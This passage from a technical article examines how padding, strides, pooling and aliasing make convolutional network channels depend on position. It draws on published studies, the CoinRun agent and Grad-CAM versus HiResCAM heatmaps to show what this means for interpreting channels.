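The two means together show whether the 1 is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, found that networks can learn to encode position much more finely in channel means. They placed a small CIFAR-10 photograph in one cell of a black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to name the cell, with one output channel per cell and global average pooling as the last step. The network named the correct cell every time on grids of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7. Reflection and replication padding gave the same result as zero padding, so the experiment doesn't show that zero padding in particular is the cause.

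The researchers shuffled the channels after pooling to show that the position information lies in which channels are active. With zero padding, accuracy at naming the cell fell to 78.8% on the smallest grid and 21.4% on the largest. When the task was to name the object, shuffling reduced accuracy only from 82.6% to 73.6% on the smallest grid and from 82.1% to 69.9% on the largest. They conclude that position depends on the order of the channels, while object identity largely does not.

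The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. CIFAR-10 always has ten classes, but the number of possible cells rises from nine on the smallest grid to 49 on the largest. On the smallest grid, where the two tasks have almost the same number of possible answers, the shuffled network did slightly better at identifying cells than objects. The steep decline on larger grids may be mostly due to the larger number of possible answers.

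The same study looked for position channels in a network trained for a practical task, segmenting street scenes by labelling every pixel. The researchers passed each image and its mirror image through the network and ranked the 2,048 channels by how much their means differed between the two. Setting the top 500 channels to zero reduced the segmentation score from 74.0% to 64.7%, while doing the same to 500 random channels reduced it only to 70.5%.

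Mirroring an image can also change a channel's mean because the channel responds to shapes facing one way. To allow for this, the researchers repeated the ranking with mirrored filters. A mirrored network given a mirrored image should produce mirrored maps with unchanged means, unless padding or strides treat the two sides differently. Removing the channels chosen this way again did more damage than removing random ones. But the ranking uses the absolute size of the difference, so it favours channels with large activations, and removing those could do more damage whether or not they encode position. A better comparison would use random channels with similar average activations.

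A further test avoids some of this problem. The researchers selected channels whose means were higher when pedestrians were on the left of the image, and others whose means were higher when they were on the right. They then scored the network on the left half only. Removing the ten strongest "left" channels worsened the score by 0.6 points, while removing the ten strongest "right" channels worsened it by 0.08. The differences are small, but they are in the expected direction and grew as the researchers removed more channels.

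### Do networks use the position information?

Islam, Jia and Bruce also trained VGG-16 from scratch with and without padding. Its score for segmenting everyday photographs was 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without, which they took as evidence that the network relies on position. Murase, Suganuma and Okatani (2020), in *How Can CNNs Use Image Position for Segmentation?*, object that removing the padding also shrinks the maps. VGG-16's last map goes from 7 by 7 to 1 by 1. A network that has to label every pixel from a single position will do badly whether or not it needs position information. Murase and colleagues add that a network may not have learned to use position information even if it is available.

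In a later experiment, Islam, Kowal and colleagues corrected for the change in size by using interpolation to enlarge the unpadded maps. The task was to find and label a small photograph in one cell of a 7 by 7 grid. On a black background, the segmentation score was 64.1% with zero padding, 9.2% without padding, and 61.9% without padding but with enlarged maps. About 96% of the apparent benefit of padding was therefore due to map size, as the objection predicts. On a white background, the three scores were 58.6%, 9.6% and 49.2%, so zero padding still scored 9.4 points higher than enlarged maps without padding.

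That gap may not be due to position information either. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that enlarging the maps misaligns them by an amount that varies across the image. An unpadded filter also covers the edge of the image less thoroughly, which could directly harm recognition there.

Changing only what fills the border is a cleaner test, because the maps stay the same size. Murase and colleagues compared zero and reflection padding in a U-Net, a network widely used for medical images, on chest X-rays and heart scans. Organs appear in similar places across patients, so position should be useful. The type of padding made no difference on clean images. On X-rays with added noise, the network with zero padding did better, and giving the network with reflection padding pixel coordinates removed the difference. The U-Net had evidently learned something about position from the zeros, but this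 helped only when noise made the image hard to read.

Results on street scenes were similar. A segmentation network trained by Islam, Kowal and colleagues scored 74.0% with zero padding and 73.9% with reflection padding. The gap was wider in the outermost 5% of the image, where the scores were 72.6% and 71.9%. In texture recognition, where location should be irrelevant, reflection padding was better in all six comparisons, by 1.1 to 3.4 points.

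Position is easy to decode from a network, but the network may hardly use it. For large objects in clear images, the borders seem to have little effect on performance. They matter more for small objects, as in the traffic-light detector, and when location happens to predict the answer in the training data, as with the red and green blocks. A border artefact can also mislead an analyst who names channels, because it can raise or lower a channel's activations in part of the map without changing the network's final answer.

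### Border effects in image generation

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. A model that learned to do this perfectly could only reproduce its training images. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) explain why convolutional models produce new images. They calculate the best that a network can do under two restrictions. These are locality, which means that each output pixel depends only on a nearby patch, and translation equivariance.

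Under both restrictions, the ideal network assembles a mosaic of patches from the training images, and a patch from any location can appear at any other. With locality alone, each patch must stay at the location it had in its training image.

For networks with zero padding, Kamb and Ganguli derive a version of the theory in which equivariance holds only partly. After they fit one quantity, the patch size at each step, the theory predicts the individual images that trained networks generate from given noise. For the best-predicted network on each of four sets of small images, the median r² (the share of the variation that the theory explains) was between 0.94 and 0.96. They report that trained models use the image's boundaries to anchor what they generate. This is plausible, because a fully equivariant model would be no more likely to put a chin at the bottom of the frame than at the top.

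For photographs of faces, the boundary-aware theory best predicted residual networks, with a median r² of about 0.96, while the locality-only theory best predicted U-Nets, at about 0.90. The locality-only theory gives each position its own set of patches. This is nearly the opposite of applying one detector everywhere, even though the U-Nets' convolutions share their weights across positions. Faces tend to fill the frame in much the same way, which may encourage this behaviour. The result shows that a network can depart far from spatial invariance when position is useful at every step.

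### Other ways to fill the border

If a layer fills the border by copying existing values, a uniform image no longer produces a mark. In the example at the start of this section, repeating the end values would turn the second row into six 3s, and the next filter would give zero everywhere. Islam, Kowal and colleagues compared several kinds of padding. They trained a separate five-layer network with each and measured how well a read-out could recover horizontal position from the last layer.

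| Padding | What fills the border | Correlation with true position |
|---|---|---|
| Partial convolution | Zeros, with the sum scaled up to compensate | 0.42 |
| Zero | Zeros | 0.41 |
| Circular | Values from the opposite edge | 0.30 |
| Replicate | Copies of the outermost values | 0.22 |
| Reflect | Mirror image of the values inside the border | 0.21 |
| None | Nothing | 0.20 |

Replicating or reflecting the border leaves barely more position information than using no padding. Circular padding leaves more, perhaps because opposite edges of a photograph seldom match, which creates a visible seam. However, of these options, only circular padding makes a stride-1 layer exactly equivariant to shifts on a finite map, provided that pixels shifted off one side re-enter at the other. With reflection, a neuron at the border still receives mirrored inputs that rarely occur in the interior.

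In the red and green test, full convolution removed any dependence on location. But when Islam and colleagues gave their read-out only photographs, its score rose from 0.01 without padding to 0.27 with one ring of zeros and 0.40 with two, the padding full convolution requires for a 3 by 3 filter. These results are consistent if we think of the photograph as an object on an endless black background. Full convolution keeps every response when the object moves, but the filters can still detect the object's edge, which is the border of the photograph.

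Kayhan and van Gemert report that full convolution helps when data are scarce. With 50 training images per ImageNet class, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%, while with the full training set accuracy was about the same with or without it. Training with full convolution took about 15% longer. Full convolution also enlarges the maps, so the accuracy comparison has a milder form of the fault that Murase and colleagues found in the studies that removed padding.

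A network can also learn what to put in the border. Mukai and Yamanaka (2023), in *Improving Translation Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks with Peripheral Prediction Padding*, trained small extra layers to predict the padding from nearby values. They cut overlapping crops from 100 photographs, segmented each crop separately, and measured the share of pixels that received different labels in different crops. It was 64.8% with zero padding and 61.0% with the most consistent version of learned padding, which had about the same segmentation accuracy but took about three times as long to train. Even ideal padding would not eliminate the disagreement, because a crop that cuts a dog in half gives the network less information than one that contains the whole animal.

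## Do strides and pooling make a channel depend on small shifts?

Strides and pooling leave a channel with neurons at only some positions, so its response to an object can change when the object moves by a single pixel. This can happen anywhere in the image, whereas padding changes the inputs of neurons near the border.

### Which shifts a strided layer preserves

Suppose a layer computes a value x(n) at every position n and keeps every second one, giving the output y(n) = x(2n). If the image moves by two pixels, the output becomes x(2n − 2) = y(n − 1), which is the old output moved by one position. If the image moves by one pixel, the output becomes x(2n − 1). These are the values at odd positions, which the layer discarded before, and usually no shift of y can reproduce them. Similarly, a layer with stride s is exactly equivariant only to shifts by multiples of s.

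The strides of successive layers multiply, so five layers with stride 2 give a total stride of 32. Only one whole-pixel shift in 1,024 is a multiple of 32 in both directions. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) gives the total stride of the classifier InceptionResNetV2 as 60, so only one shift in 3,600 is a multiple of its stride in both directions. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) lists the belief that modern convolutional networks are equivariant as a common misconception.

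Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, measured the loss of shift equivariance layer by layer in a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, with borders that wrap around. Every layer before the first subsampling was perfectly equivariant. After it, the layers were equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 2 pixels, and each later pooling layer doubled that number.

With a total stride of s, all the neurons in a channel still perform the same computation, but they are centred only on every s-th pixel. An object centred between those pixels is off-centre for every neuron in the channel.

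### Aliasing

A stride-2 layer that keeps every other value of the row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, starting with the first, outputs 1, 1, 1, 1. If the row shifts by one pixel, the layer outputs 0, 0, 0, 0. The finest possible stripes become a uniform map whose brightness depends on the shift.

This is aliasing, in which a pattern that varies too quickly for the sampling grid looks like a slower one. It also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards. To avoid it, the sampling theorem requires a sampling rate of more than twice the highest frequency in the signal. At stride 2, a map therefore keeps only patterns that take more than four positions to repeat. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) shows that when an image moves, its aliased components move by the wrong amount, and sometimes in the opposite direction.

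Max pooling has the same problem. Splitting the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into pairs and keeping the larger value of each gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one pixel and the last value re-enters at the front, it becomes 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Pooling then gives 1, 1, 1, 1, and the channel's mean doubles from 0.5 to 1.

Zhang, who uses this example, splits max pooling into two steps. The first takes the maximum of each pair of neighbours at every position, which is equivariant. For the original row it gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The second keeps every second value, which causes the aliasing. Zhang blurs between the two steps, the standard remedy in signal processing. With the weights ¼, ½, ¼, the pooled row is 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it. The two maps still differ, but both have a mean of 0.75.

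### When the mean survives a shift

Whether a channel's mean is stable under small shifts depends on how quickly each neuron's response falls off as a feature moves away from the centre of its receptive field. Azulay and Weiss consider a channel that responds only when part of an object is exactly at the centre of a receptive field. At stride 2, the channel responds when the part is on an even pixel but not when it is on an odd one. If the response falls off gradually instead, several neighbouring neurons respond to the part at once, and their total can stay constant as it moves.

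They prove a general version of this. If interpolation can recover the values at all positions from the sampled ones, then the sum over the sampled positions is a fixed fraction of the sum over all positions. A shift changes neither sum, though it still changes the values of individual neurons.

Blurring before subsampling satisfies this condition for that layer, but the condition can fail again after the next nonlinearity. The following example, adapted from Azulay and Weiss, blurs a single bright pixel with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1.

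| Step | Pixel at position 4 | Pixel at position 3 |
|---|---|---|
| After the blur | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 |
| Every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 1, 6, 1, 0 |
| After a bias of −5 and a ReLU | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

The sampled values add up to 8 in both cases, but only the second map has a value high enough to pass the ReLU. A channel's stability therefore depends on the learned weights and biases, and an analyst cannot infer it from the fact that the network uses a blur.

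### Choosing the grid to suit the image

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, found an exact solution for whole-pixel shifts. At stride 2, a row has two sampling grids, the odd positions and the even ones, and a two-dimensional map has four. Shifting the image only moves values from one grid to another. An ordinary layer always keeps the same grid, while their layer, adaptive polyphase sampling, keeps the grid with the largest sum of squares.

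In the pooling example, the dense maxima are 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The odd grid holds 0, 1, 0, 1 and the even grid 1, 1, 1, 1, so the layer keeps the even one. After the shift, the four 1s are on the odd grid, so the layer keeps that one instead. The layer's output is the same in both cases, and so is the output of a later ReLU. If the borders wrap around and the network ends with global average pooling, the class scores are exactly invariant, even before training, except when two grids tie.

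*Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the fixed rule with a learned one. It also points out that invariance alone is a poor goal, because a network that always outputs zero is perfectly invariant.

Adaptive sampling makes individual neurons harder to analyse. The layer uses all its channels to choose one sampling grid for the whole map, so a change in one corner of a photograph can change the grid everywhere. A neuron therefore has no fixed place in the image, and its activation depends on more than the patch around it. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) notes that the output always shifts when the input does, but by an amount that depends on the chosen grid, so the layer is not equivariant in the usual sense.

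### Measuring the error of one channel

To find out how far a channel is from equivariance, an experimenter can shift the image, shift the resulting map back, and compare it with the original map. Let f(x) be the channel's map for image x, and let Tₜ be a shift by t pixels. The relative equivariance error is

E(t) = ‖T₋ₜ f(Tₜ x) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. With a total stride of s, shifting the map back by t pixels means moving it by t / s positions. An error of 0 means that the map moved exactly with the image, and an error of 1 means that the discrepancy is as large as the map itself. The experimenter would average E over many images and shifts, leaving out images that hardly activate the channel, because dividing by a tiny number inflates the result.

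The table applies this to the pooling example with a one-pixel shift. The shifted maps are uniform, so moving them back by half a position does not change them.

| Subsampling | Original map | Map after the shift | Relative error | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | +100% |
| Max pooling with blur | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.32 | 0 |
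| Max pooling with adaptive sampling | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, blurring makes the mean perfectly stable, but the map still changes by about a third, so the two are worth measuring separately.

Moving a real map by a fraction of a position requires interpolation, which adds error. Chaman and Dokmanić avoid this by trying whole-position shifts of the map and keeping the best match. They moved one CIFAR-10 image diagonally by a pixel and plotted the error in the most active channels of a ResNet-18's last three residual layers. The maps had small differences with blurring and none with adaptive sampling.

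### The Lie derivative and the sources of error

A one-pixel shift of the image becomes a shift of half a position after the first stride-2 layer and a quarter after the second. Deep layers therefore mostly receive fractional shifts, and for these even a ReLU is not equivariant. For example, if two neighbouring values are −1 and 1, shifting the map by half a position with linear interpolation gives 0 between them, and the ReLU leaves that at 0. Applying the ReLU first gives 0 and 1, and the same shift then gives 0.5. The ReLU introduces a sharp corner, which contains frequencies too high for the grid to represent.

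Gruver and colleagues measure this kind of error with the Lie derivative, which is the rate at which a function departs from equivariance as the shift begins:

L f(x) = lim (1/t) · [T₋ₜ f(Tₜ x) − f(x)] as t → 0

They square its length, divide by the number of outputs and average over images to get the local equivariance error. Class scores have no position, so shifting them back does nothing.

The advantage of a derivative is that it obeys the chain rule. If layer h comes before layer f, then

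L(f ∘ h)(x) = (L f)(h(x)) + J · (L h)(x)

where J is the matrix that converts small changes in h's output into changes in f's output. The error of a whole network is therefore a sum with one term per layer, and each term is the layer's own error after the later layers have amplified or reduced it. (The terms can partly cancel, so their sizes need not add up to the size of the total.)

Gruver and colleagues used 100 ImageNet images and found that much of the error in convolutional networks came from downsampling and nonlinearities. In vision transformers, the largest single source was the initial division into patches, which is in effect a convolution with a large stride. The rest was spread evenly over the normalisation, attention and other nonlinear layers. In ResNet-50, each layer contributed almost the same share of the error for rotation and scaling as for shifts, which suggests that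 aliasing is the main cause in all three cases. Tests that use only whole-pixel shifts miss the contribution of the nonlinearities.

Some normalisation layers are translation-equivariant and others are not. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), which tested five common types, attributes the difference to two design choices: which dimensions the learned scale and offset apply to, and how the layer computes the standard deviation.

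Across 410 classifiers, more accurate models had lower equivariance error. At equal accuracy, Gruver and colleagues found no significant difference between convolutional networks and transformers, although only convolutional networks have equivariance built into their design. More parameters, more data and better training recipes reduced the error more than Zhang's blurring did. But this error is measured at the output, and the matrix J gives almost no weight to a channel that later layers don't use. Training could therefore lower the error by making later layers less sensitive to unstable channels, without making any channel more stable.

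### How often do classifiers change their answer?

Most published measurements concern the final classification. Azulay and Weiss tested six pretrained networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. In one test, they cropped each image to the usual size and moved the crop diagonally by one pixel. In another, they shrank the image to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The top prediction of the PyTorch version of ResNet-50 changed for 6.1% of the crops and 20% of the small images. The highest rates, for other networks and tests, approached 30%.

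Part of the result arises because the networks had not been trained on small pictures surrounded by black. When the embedded picture was close to the usual size, the rate fell to about 10%. Among the crops, predictions were almost perfectly stable for images that closely resembled training images, but changed up to about 30% of the time for unusual ones. Azulay and Weiss conclude that training on shifted images teaches a network to tolerate shifts only in images like those it was trained on. A small network they trained on CIFAR-10 without any subsampling was perfectly invariant and about as accurate as one with subsampling, but the same design would require a great deal of computation for large images.

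Zhang measured consistency, the share of images that a network classifies the same way at two random shifts. On ImageNet, the strongest blur raised ResNet-50's consistency from 89.2% to 91.3%, removing about a fifth of the disagreements. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, which is surprising because blurring discards detail. On CIFAR-10, with no shifted images in training, a wider blur raised VGG's consistency from 88.1% to 98.1%. When Zhang trained the blur's weights as well, consistency fell, presumably because the training objective includes no term for it.

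With borders that wrap around, adaptive sampling raised the consistency of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet from 80.4% to 100% and its accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. With zero padding and shifted crops on CIFAR-10, consistency rose only from 90.8% to 95.1%, because shifting the crop brings in new content at the edges and padding lets the effects of that content spread.

Newer models still have this problem. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) reports that a one-pixel shift can significantly change the representation of about 40% of test images in OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two widely used image models. Realistic one-pixel shifts, which bring new content into the frame, could still fool models designed to handle wrap-around shifts 11% of the time.

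*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) compared three versions of XCiT-Small, a transformer that begins with strided convolutions. The alias-free version filters out high frequencies before each subsampling step and applies nonlinearities at a temporarily higher resolution. The table shows ImageNet results for wrap-around shifts.

| Version | Accuracy | Same class after a whole-pixel shift | Same class after a half-pixel shift | Training time |
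|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

Adaptive sampling is exact only for whole-pixel shifts. The alias-free version of the transformer also handles fractional shifts, but takes seven times as long to train as the original. It is not quite exact, because it keeps the usual smooth nonlinearity, GELU. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) had achieved exact invariance by using polynomials instead. A polynomial raises a signal's highest frequency only by a known factor, so a fixed increase in resolution is enough to prevent aliasing. In the transformer, however, polynomials reduced accuracy significantly.

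### A stable answer can hide an unstable channel

A change in the predicted class does not show which channels changed. If two classes are nearly tied, slight changes in many channels can reverse their order. To allow for this, Azulay and Weiss also measured the probability of the top class, which changed by an average of 8.6 percentage points for ResNet-50 with the small images. Near ties are therefore not the whole explanation, but this probability also describes only the network's output.

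A network's output can stay the same when the input shifts even though its channels change. Suppose that, at stride 2, each neuron in channel A copies the pixel at its own centre and each neuron in channel B copies the pixel to the right of it. A single bright pixel then activates A at even positions and B at odd ones. If the class score is the sum of the two channels' spatial means, it stays constant as the pixel moves, while each channel switches fully on and off. Removing A would lower the score only when the pixel is at an even position.

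Azulay and Weiss plotted a few maps from trained networks that behave rather like A. In the last layers of two of the three networks, the response was strong when the object was at one position and absent after a small shift. In VGG-16, the response was blurrier and its sum seemed to stay about the same after the shift. These are selected examples, so they do not show how common such channels are.

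### Reading one neuron, or averaging the map

A neuron's activation in a single photograph reflects one alignment between the object and the grid. To measure how much the alignment matters, an analyst can shift the photograph horizontally and vertically by every offset smaller than the total stride. This takes 64 runs at a total stride of 8 and 1,024 at 32, though a random sample of offsets would usually be enough. Checking the neighbouring neurons as well helps show whether a response has disappeared or only moved to the next position.

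Averaging over the map does not remove the dependence on small shifts, because the mean includes only the positions that the network kept. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found that the accuracy of VGG networks with global average pooling still oscillated as the image moved, peaking when the shift was a multiple of the pooling stride and falling in between. A mean over all offsets and positions is stable, apart from border effects, because together they cover every pixel.

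An analyst can also compute the missing positions directly by setting a trained network's strides to 1 and spacing out the weights of the later filters to match. The network then produces a full-resolution map that includes the original values. This requires no retraining, but Zhang estimates that the later blocks of VGG then need between 4 and 256 times as much computation.

Methods that combine data from thousands of photographs are probably less affected, since the objects in them appear at every alignment. The risk is greater when an analyst compares two versions of one image, such as a street with and without a car. If shifting the original by one pixel changes the channel's mean as much as removing the car does, the comparison is not evidence that the channel detects cars.

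## Can one channel serve different purposes at different positions?

Padding and strides affect what a channel's neurons compute and which parts of the image they are centred on. But even if every neuron computes the same function, a channel's activations can mean different things in different places, either because the image patches there differ or because later layers weight the activations differently. An analyst cannot detect this from the channel's filter and has to look at the images and the later layers.

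### Coins on the right, a speed display in the corner

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level, avoiding enemies and buzzsaws, to reach a coin at the end. In 2020, researchers studied a convolutional network trained to play it for about two billion time steps. The network has no memory and receives one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time, so it cannot calculate the character's speed by comparing images. The game therefore draws two small squares in the top left corner of each image. The shade of the first square gives the horizontal speed, from black for full speed left to white for full speed right, and the shade of the second gives the vertical speed.

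These images clearly do not meet the condition that inputs are similar everywhere, because their contents depend heavily on position. The character is always in the centre, the speed squares are always in the top left corner, and coins never appear in the left half. The researchers focused on the third of the network's five convolutional layers, where a neuron's receptive field is 24 by 24 pixels. A neuron near the right edge of that layer never receives input from the speed squares, and one in the top left corner never receives input from a coin.

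The researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation to find directions in the layer, treating every position as a separate sample. Most of these directions were close to a single channel. The researchers labelled each direction by looking at patches that activated it strongly. Some labels were ambiguous, such as "velocity info or left edge of screen".

For each position in the map, they then searched a few thousand images for the one with the strongest activation there, cut out the matching patch, and put it at the same place in a grid. They limited how often one image could appear and made patches with weak activations transparent. The grid has the same layout as the game screen, so it shows what activates the direction in each part of the screen.

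For the direction that detects coins, the left half of the grid was mostly transparent except for white squares in the top left corner. The direction also responds strongly to the speed display when the character is running right at full speed. An average over the map would mix the two signals, and a gallery of the strongest patches from all positions might not include the white squares if coins produced higher activations.

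The neurons in the corner apply the same weights as the channel's other neurons, and a coin and a white square both happen to activate neurons with those weights. The researchers suspected that the network identifies objects from small configurations of pixels, which would make such overlaps likely. A single description covering both patterns would be less useful to an analyst than two descriptions with their locations. The network can still distinguish the patterns because they never appear in each other's positions and its dense layers have separate weights for different positions.

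A transparent patch means only that no image in the sample strongly activated the direction at that position. The neurons there may still be able to respond to coins. If an experimenter pasted a coin into the left half of the screen, those neurons should respond much like the ones on the right.

### Removing a direction at every position

The same study also provides evidence in favour of treating a direction as one detector. The researchers tried to make the network blind to one kind of object by editing the filters of the next layer. For a direction v, they multiplied the weights at every offset by

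P = I − v vᵀ / ‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the activations that lies along v before the next filter uses them. Because v was close to a single channel, the edit was roughly equivalent to disconnecting that channel from the next layer at all positions.

They made one edit for buzzsaws and another for enemies moving left, and tested each version of the network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the share of levels the agent failed, by cause.

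| Cause of failure | Original network | Buzzsaw edit | Left-moving enemy edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes, or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

The buzzsaw edit was very selective. If the buzzsaw direction had also carried essential information about something else elsewhere on the screen, removing it everywhere should have caused other failures. The enemy edit was slightly less selective, perhaps because enemies can change which way they move.

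Neither edit removed the coin direction, however, so the results don't show whether removing it would also disrupt the network's use of the speed display. The buzzsaw edit was incomplete. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible, the original network failed because of them in 32.20% of levels, so the edited network must still have had other ways to detect them.

### How a dense layer can use one channel in two ways

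Even if the inputs were similar everywhere, later layers could still use a channel's activations differently at different positions. Suppose the class score s comes directly from a convolutional layer's maps. Then

s = b + Σ_c Σ_p w(c, p) · A(c, p)

where A(c, p) is the activation of channel c at position p, w(c, p) is its weight for the class, and b is a bias. With global average pooling over N positions, w(c, p) equals w(c) / N at every position.

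With a dense layer, the weights can vary, so it helps to write each one as the channel's average weight plus a remainder, w(c, p) = w̄(c) + d(c, p). The remainders for each channel add up to zero, and the score becomes

s = b + Σ_c w̄(c) · Σ_p A(c, p) + Σ_c Σ_p d(c, p) · A(c, p)

The first sum depends only on the channel totals, and the second depends on where the activations are. Global average pooling makes the second sum zero. With a dense layer, the second sum can be larger than the first, and an analyst cannot calculate it from the channel totals alone.

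Take a channel with two positions, each with an activation of 3. The dense layer gives the left position a weight of +1 and the right position a weight of −1.

| Intervention | Left activation | Right activation | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Ablate the whole channel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate the left neuron | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Ablate the right neuron | 3 | 0 | 3 |

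The network uses the channel to compare the two sides. Ablating the left neuron shows this, but ablating the whole channel does not, because the two contributions cancel.

Using more images may not help. If the pattern appears only on the left in half of the images and only on the right in the rest, ablating the channel lowers the score by 3 in the first group and raises it by 3 in the second, so the average change is again zero. Averaging the absolute changes would give 3 and show that the channel matters.

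Opposite effects within one channel also occur in trained networks. The CoinRun researchers measured how much each neuron contributed to the network's estimate of its chance of completing the level. They used integrated gradients, which increases all of a layer's activations gradually from zero to their actual values and tracks how sensitive the output is to each one along the way. If F computes the output from the layer's activations, then

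contribution of A(c, p) = A(c, p) · ∫₀¹ F′(c, p; αA) dα

where F′(c, p; αA) is the rate at which the output changes with that activation when all activations are at a fraction α of their actual values. The contributions add up to the difference between the actual output and the output when the whole layer is zero.

In one image, the buzzsaw channel contributed positively at one position and negatively at a neighbouring one. The researchers' best guess was that correlated inputs let the network reach the same total in several ways. For example, if coins and long walls always appear together and should raise the estimate by 2%, the network could add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Opposite signs therefore show that the network uses two activations differently, but not that they have opposite meanings, such as a buzzsaw being good at one position and bad at the other.

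### Heatmaps that average over positions

Grad-CAM is a popular method for showing which parts of an image raised a class score. It first calculates the gradient of the score with respect to each activation, which is the rate at which the score would change if that activation increased. It then averages the gradients over each channel's positions to get one weight per channel, and uses these weights to add up the activation maps:

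α(c) = (1/N) Σ_p ∂s/∂A(c, p)

Grad-CAM(p) = Σ_c α(c) · A(c, p)

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, point out that the averaging can make the map highlight places the network did not use. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

HiResCAM(p) = Σ_c ∂s/∂A(c, p) · A(c, p)

In the two-position example, the gradients are the dense layer's weights. The table compares the methods for three sets of weights, with the activation fixed at 3 in both positions.

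| Weights (left, right) | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | 0, 0 | 3, −3 |
| +1, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 3, 0 |
| +0.5, +0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

In the first row, the average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM misses the channel. In the second, it highlights the right side, which has no effect on the score. It gives the same map in the third row, where both sides affect the score. Analysts normally set negative values to zero before displaying a heatmap, so they need the raw map to see HiResCAM's −3.

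Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is faithful when a network ends in a single dense layer and the method is applied to the last convolutional layer. The network then computes the class score by adding up the values in the map and the bias. If global average pooling comes before the dense layer, as in a standard ResNet or GoogLeNet, all positions in a channel of the last convolutional layer have the same gradient, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map there. Neither method is guaranteed to be faithful for networks with several dense layers.

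To compare the methods on photographs, Draelos and Carin removed global average pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, so that a dense layer received the maps directly. Across 20 kinds of object and both networks, the mean distance between the Grad-CAM map and the network's calculation ranged from 0.63 to 3.03. The distance for HiResCAM was zero, but this follows from the proof, so the experiment measures how much the two methods differ.

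Grad-CAM's maps nevertheless overlapped slightly more with the labelled objects (for the ResNet, 31.8% against 29.1%), and crowd workers judged them more focused on the object for most classes. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap is the wrong test of an explanation, because a network may recognise a boat by the water around it. People may trust Grad-CAM more because its maps look sensible, even when those maps are less accurate.

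Grad-CAM's errors in location could mislead doctors. In Draelos and Carin's chest scan examples, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) extends Grad-CAM to three-dimensional scans and also attributes these errors to the averaging step.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested heatmaps on a network that could not use part of the image. They removed VGG-16's final max pooling so that the first dense layer received all 14 rows of the last convolutional layer's maps. They then held that dense layer's weights for the bottom nine rows at zero throughout training. The receptive fields of the upper rows extend below those rows, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, had no effect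 on the output. The network still reached 87.0% top-five accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made 200 images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible part. The invisible part accounted for about 22% of the Grad-CAM map's magnitude (the square root of the sum of squares). Its share was between 18% and 56% for six similar methods, and zero for HiResCAM. They also prove that this error does not depend on training. In a simple network with random weights, more than 20 filters and no connection to the lower half of the map, Grad-CAM is positive on average wherever there is something in the image.

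HiResCAM had a different fault, which was that its map, when enlarged to the size of the image, was blank over the bottom 61%, although only the bottom 24% had no effect. The map shows which neurons the dense layer used, but a neuron's evidence can come from anywhere in its receptive field. Even a faithful heatmap therefore locates neurons more precisely than it locates the evidence in the photograph.

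### Horizontal bands in shared filters

A network with global average pooling before its dense layer cannot weight the top and bottom of the last feature map differently. Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) found in *Weight Banding* that the filters just before the pooling seem to compensate for this. In InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the filters of the last convolutional layer contain horizontal stripes. Each filter weights its input channels differently in its upper, middle and lower rows, but the weights hardly change from left to right.

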